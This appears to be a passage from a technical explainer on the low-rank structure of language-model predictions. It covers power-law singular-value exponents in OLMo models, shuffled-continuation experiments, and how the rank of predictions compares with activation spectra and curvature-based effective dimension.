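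The singular values fell roughly as a power law, σᵢ ∝ i^(−α). The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7B and between 0.561 and 0.573 for four smaller models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. Before training, OLMo-1B had an exponent of only 0.374. After training, its exponent varied somewhat with the text, from 0.539 on general web pages to 0.598 on scientific papers.

Training therefore creates the steeper decay, but the predictions don't keep getting easier to compress as training continues. In OLMo-1B, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and their low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in training and then slowly rose.

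### An exponent just above one half

Keeping the first r singular values leaves a squared error proportional to

(r + 1)^(−2α) + (r + 2)^(−2α) + …

up to the number of rows. If α is greater than 1/2, the sum of all the squared singular values approaches a finite limit as the matrix grows. A fixed rank can then reach any chosen relative accuracy, however large the matrix becomes. If α is less than 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so in theory the difference is enormous.

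An exponent of 0.536 is so close to the threshold that the fixed rank is enormous. The table gives the rank that would retain 90% of the sum of squares if the singular values followed each power law exactly.

| Rows in the matrix | α = 0.374 (untrained OLMo-1B) | α = 0.536 (OLMo-7B) | α = 0.598 (OLMo-1B, scientific papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 703 | 384 | 231 |
| 10,000 | 6,830 | 2,590 | 974 |
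| 1,000,000 | 666,000 | 98,300 | 8,040 |
| No limit | no finite rank | about 44 trillion | about 72,000 |

Real matrices probably need fewer components than this, because the largest singular value, which Golowich, Liu and Shetty left out of the fit, is likely to exceed what the power law predicts. They subtract an average over tokens but not over histories, so the first component can capture whatever the model predicts after a given future regardless of the history. But they also observe that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. For OLMo-7B, a fall of 0.04 would take the exponent below the threshold.

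Squared error is also a strict standard for predictions. For each history and future, the KL divergence is at most half the squared error summed over tokens. So a small squared error guarantees nearly unchanged predictions, but a large one may also change them little if the error is mostly on very unlikely tokens.

A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), measured the average absolute error for OLMo-2-1B at ranks from 5 to 500. The error was almost the same for matrices with a half or a quarter of the entries, which suggests that it would stay similar in much larger ones. But it fell with rank r only as about r^(−0.1), so halving it would take roughly a thousand times the rank. The paper also proves that an algorithm that queries a model's logits can efficiently learn the model if its matrix is close enough to low-rank,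 but the proof requires the error to fall much faster with rank than it did in these measurements.

### Continuations made of shuffled tokens

In a low-rank matrix, some rows are approximately linear combinations of others, so one can estimate the model's predictions after some histories from its predictions after others. Golowich, Liu and Shetty tested whether these relations depend on the futures. They shuffled the tokens of all the futures together, which turned each future into nonsense, and used OLMo-1B to compute a second matrix for the same 10,000 histories. They then compared the two low-rank approximations by their column spaces, which describe how predictions vary from one history to another.

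At ranks from 10 to 322, a large share of the principal angles between the two column spaces were close to zero. Random subspaces of rank 322 would have overlapped by only 0.03. The column spaces of different trained models also overlapped far more than expected by chance. The linear relations therefore depend more on the histories than on the particular continuation or model.

Shared subject matter may account for some of this. A history about aviation could make words about aircraft more likely after almost any future, sensible or not. In the original matrix, the row for a fragment about an airfield in Nigeria was most similar to the row for a fragment about an air base in Canada.

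Golowich, Liu and Shetty also used the relations to generate text. Using 10,000 futures, they fitted weights that expressed a target history's scores as a combination of the scores of 40,000 other histories. To generate each token, they ran the model on each of the other histories followed by the tokens generated so far, and combined the logits with the same weights. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's real predictions for the target, summed over 15 tokens and averaged over 250 generated texts. In the last column, shuffled tokens replaced both the other histories and the futures used for fitting.

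| Source of the predictions | Ordinary text | Shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of 40,000 histories | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| Combination fitted without any futures | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| Model that sees only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| The same model earlier in training | 6.46 | 6.55 |

The second row tests how much of the result the softmax bottleneck alone could explain. Weights fitted only to the token right after each history work well for the first generated token but poorly for later ones, so relations that hold across many futures contain extra information. The experiment uses 40,000 weights, so it doesn't show that a few hundred dimensions are enough. Fitting the weights also required the model's scores for the target history followed by each of the 10,000 futures.

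### Output rank and activation rank

Squared singular values correspond to the variances of principal components, so an exponent of 0.536 for singular values is equivalent to 1.07 for variances. This is within the range of exponents researchers have reported for activations. If an activation spectrum had that exponent, it would take about 1,240 of 4,096 components to explain 90% of the variance, so the spectrum that counts as low-rank for predictions would look fairly broad for activations.

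The similar exponents do not mean that the two matrices have the same structure. Each row of the activation matrix represents one token in context, while each row of the extended logit matrix represents a whole history. The activation matrix always has d columns, but the extended logit matrix gains columns with every future added. PCA also subtracts the average row from the activation matrix, while the extended logit matrix keeps it.

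Noisy parity, a task from cryptography, shows that predictions can have low rank even when activations are high-dimensional. In an example of this task, a text consists of 100 random bits followed by one more bit. With a probability of 90%, the last bit indicates whether the number of ones in 20 particular positions is odd, and otherwise it is the opposite. Golowich, Liu and Shetty show that the extended logit matrix for such a task has rank at most 2. For histories of a given length, the matrix has only two different rows, because the predictions depend only on whether the number of ones so far in the chosen positions is odd or even.

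A transformer could still solve this task with activations that vary in 100 dimensions. Suppose an attention layer copies each of the 100 bits into its own direction at the last position, and later layers compute the answer. The activations after the attention layer then have equal variance in 100 directions, although the output takes only two values.

Truncation by variance could also ruin these predictions. If the 20 relevant bits have very slightly less variance than the others, PCA discards one of them first. The other 99 components still account for about 99% of the variance, but the remaining 19 relevant bits carry no information about whether the full count is odd. The best achievable loss on the last bit rises from 0.33 to 0.69, the loss from guessing.

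The secret-number example is the opposite case. Its extended logit matrix has rank 100, but the model could store the secret as a position along a single direction and use a nonlinear calculation to compare it with the number in the question. The rank of the extended matrix is the number of values needed to summarize each history linearly, but a transformer can use its summary nonlinearly.

A model's exact prediction function does not determine its activation spectrum, as Picozzi (2026) emphasises in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. For example, if activations vary equally along two directions, we can stretch the first by a factor of ten and change the next layer to undo the stretch. Every prediction stays the same, but the first component now explains 99% of the variance instead of 50%. Normalisation prevents such a change inside a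 standard transformer unless we also alter the normalisation step, so training on a given architecture may still favour certain spectra.

### Counting directions by their effect on predictions

Picozzi instead ranks directions by their effect on the predictions, using the curvature matrix G from the discussion of truncation. For the final activation, it equals

G = Σ pᵥ (wᵥ − w̄)(wᵥ − w̄)ᵀ,

where pᵥ is the probability of token v and w̄ is the average token vector, weighted by probability. If only two tokens are possible, G has rank 1, because the only movement that matters is one that favours one token over the other. With m possible tokens, at most m − 1 directions matter.

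Picozzi turns the eigenvalues λᵢ of this matrix into an effective dimension,

N(t) = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + t).

A direction adds almost 1 to the count if its eigenvalue is far above the threshold t, and almost 0 if it is far below. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the ith eigenvalue fell roughly as 1/i from i = 2 to i = 80 and more steeply after that.

This count also depends on the required accuracy. If the 1/i pattern continued through all 1,024 dimensions of a small model, the effective dimension would be 46 with t at a tenth of the largest eigenvalue, about 240 at a hundredth and 705 at a thousandth. The real counts are lower because the actual spectrum has a steeper tail. For comparison, a 1/i spectrum in 4,096 dimensions has a participation ratio of about 48, within the range that Shafran and Geva found in later layers.

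The spread of probability over tokens explains much of this spectrum. Picozzi standardised the token vectors, multiplied each token's probability by its vector's squared distance from the average, and sorted the results. For nine models from five families not used to design the method, the sorted list predicted the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues, typically to within a factor of about 1.2. The number of directions that affect a prediction therefore depends largely on how many next tokens are plausible, which depends partly on the text.

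This may be why different models agree more closely in their predictions than in their activations. Picozzi gave ten models the same 200 sentence beginnings and measured the distance between every pair of beginnings, first by next-token probabilities and then by activations. The average rank correlation of these distances between models was 0.88 for predictions and 0.62 for middle-layer activations. Some of the gap may come from measuring activations by cosine, which a few very large entries can dominate.

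These effective dimensions apply to one context at a time, and different contexts can use different directions. For example, subtracting one token's vector from the vectors of 4,096 other tokens can give 4,096 independent directions. If the only plausible next tokens in a context are the subtracted token and one of the others, the prediction depends on a single direction. Predictions across 4,096 such contexts, one for each of the other tokens, together depend on all 4,096 dimensions.
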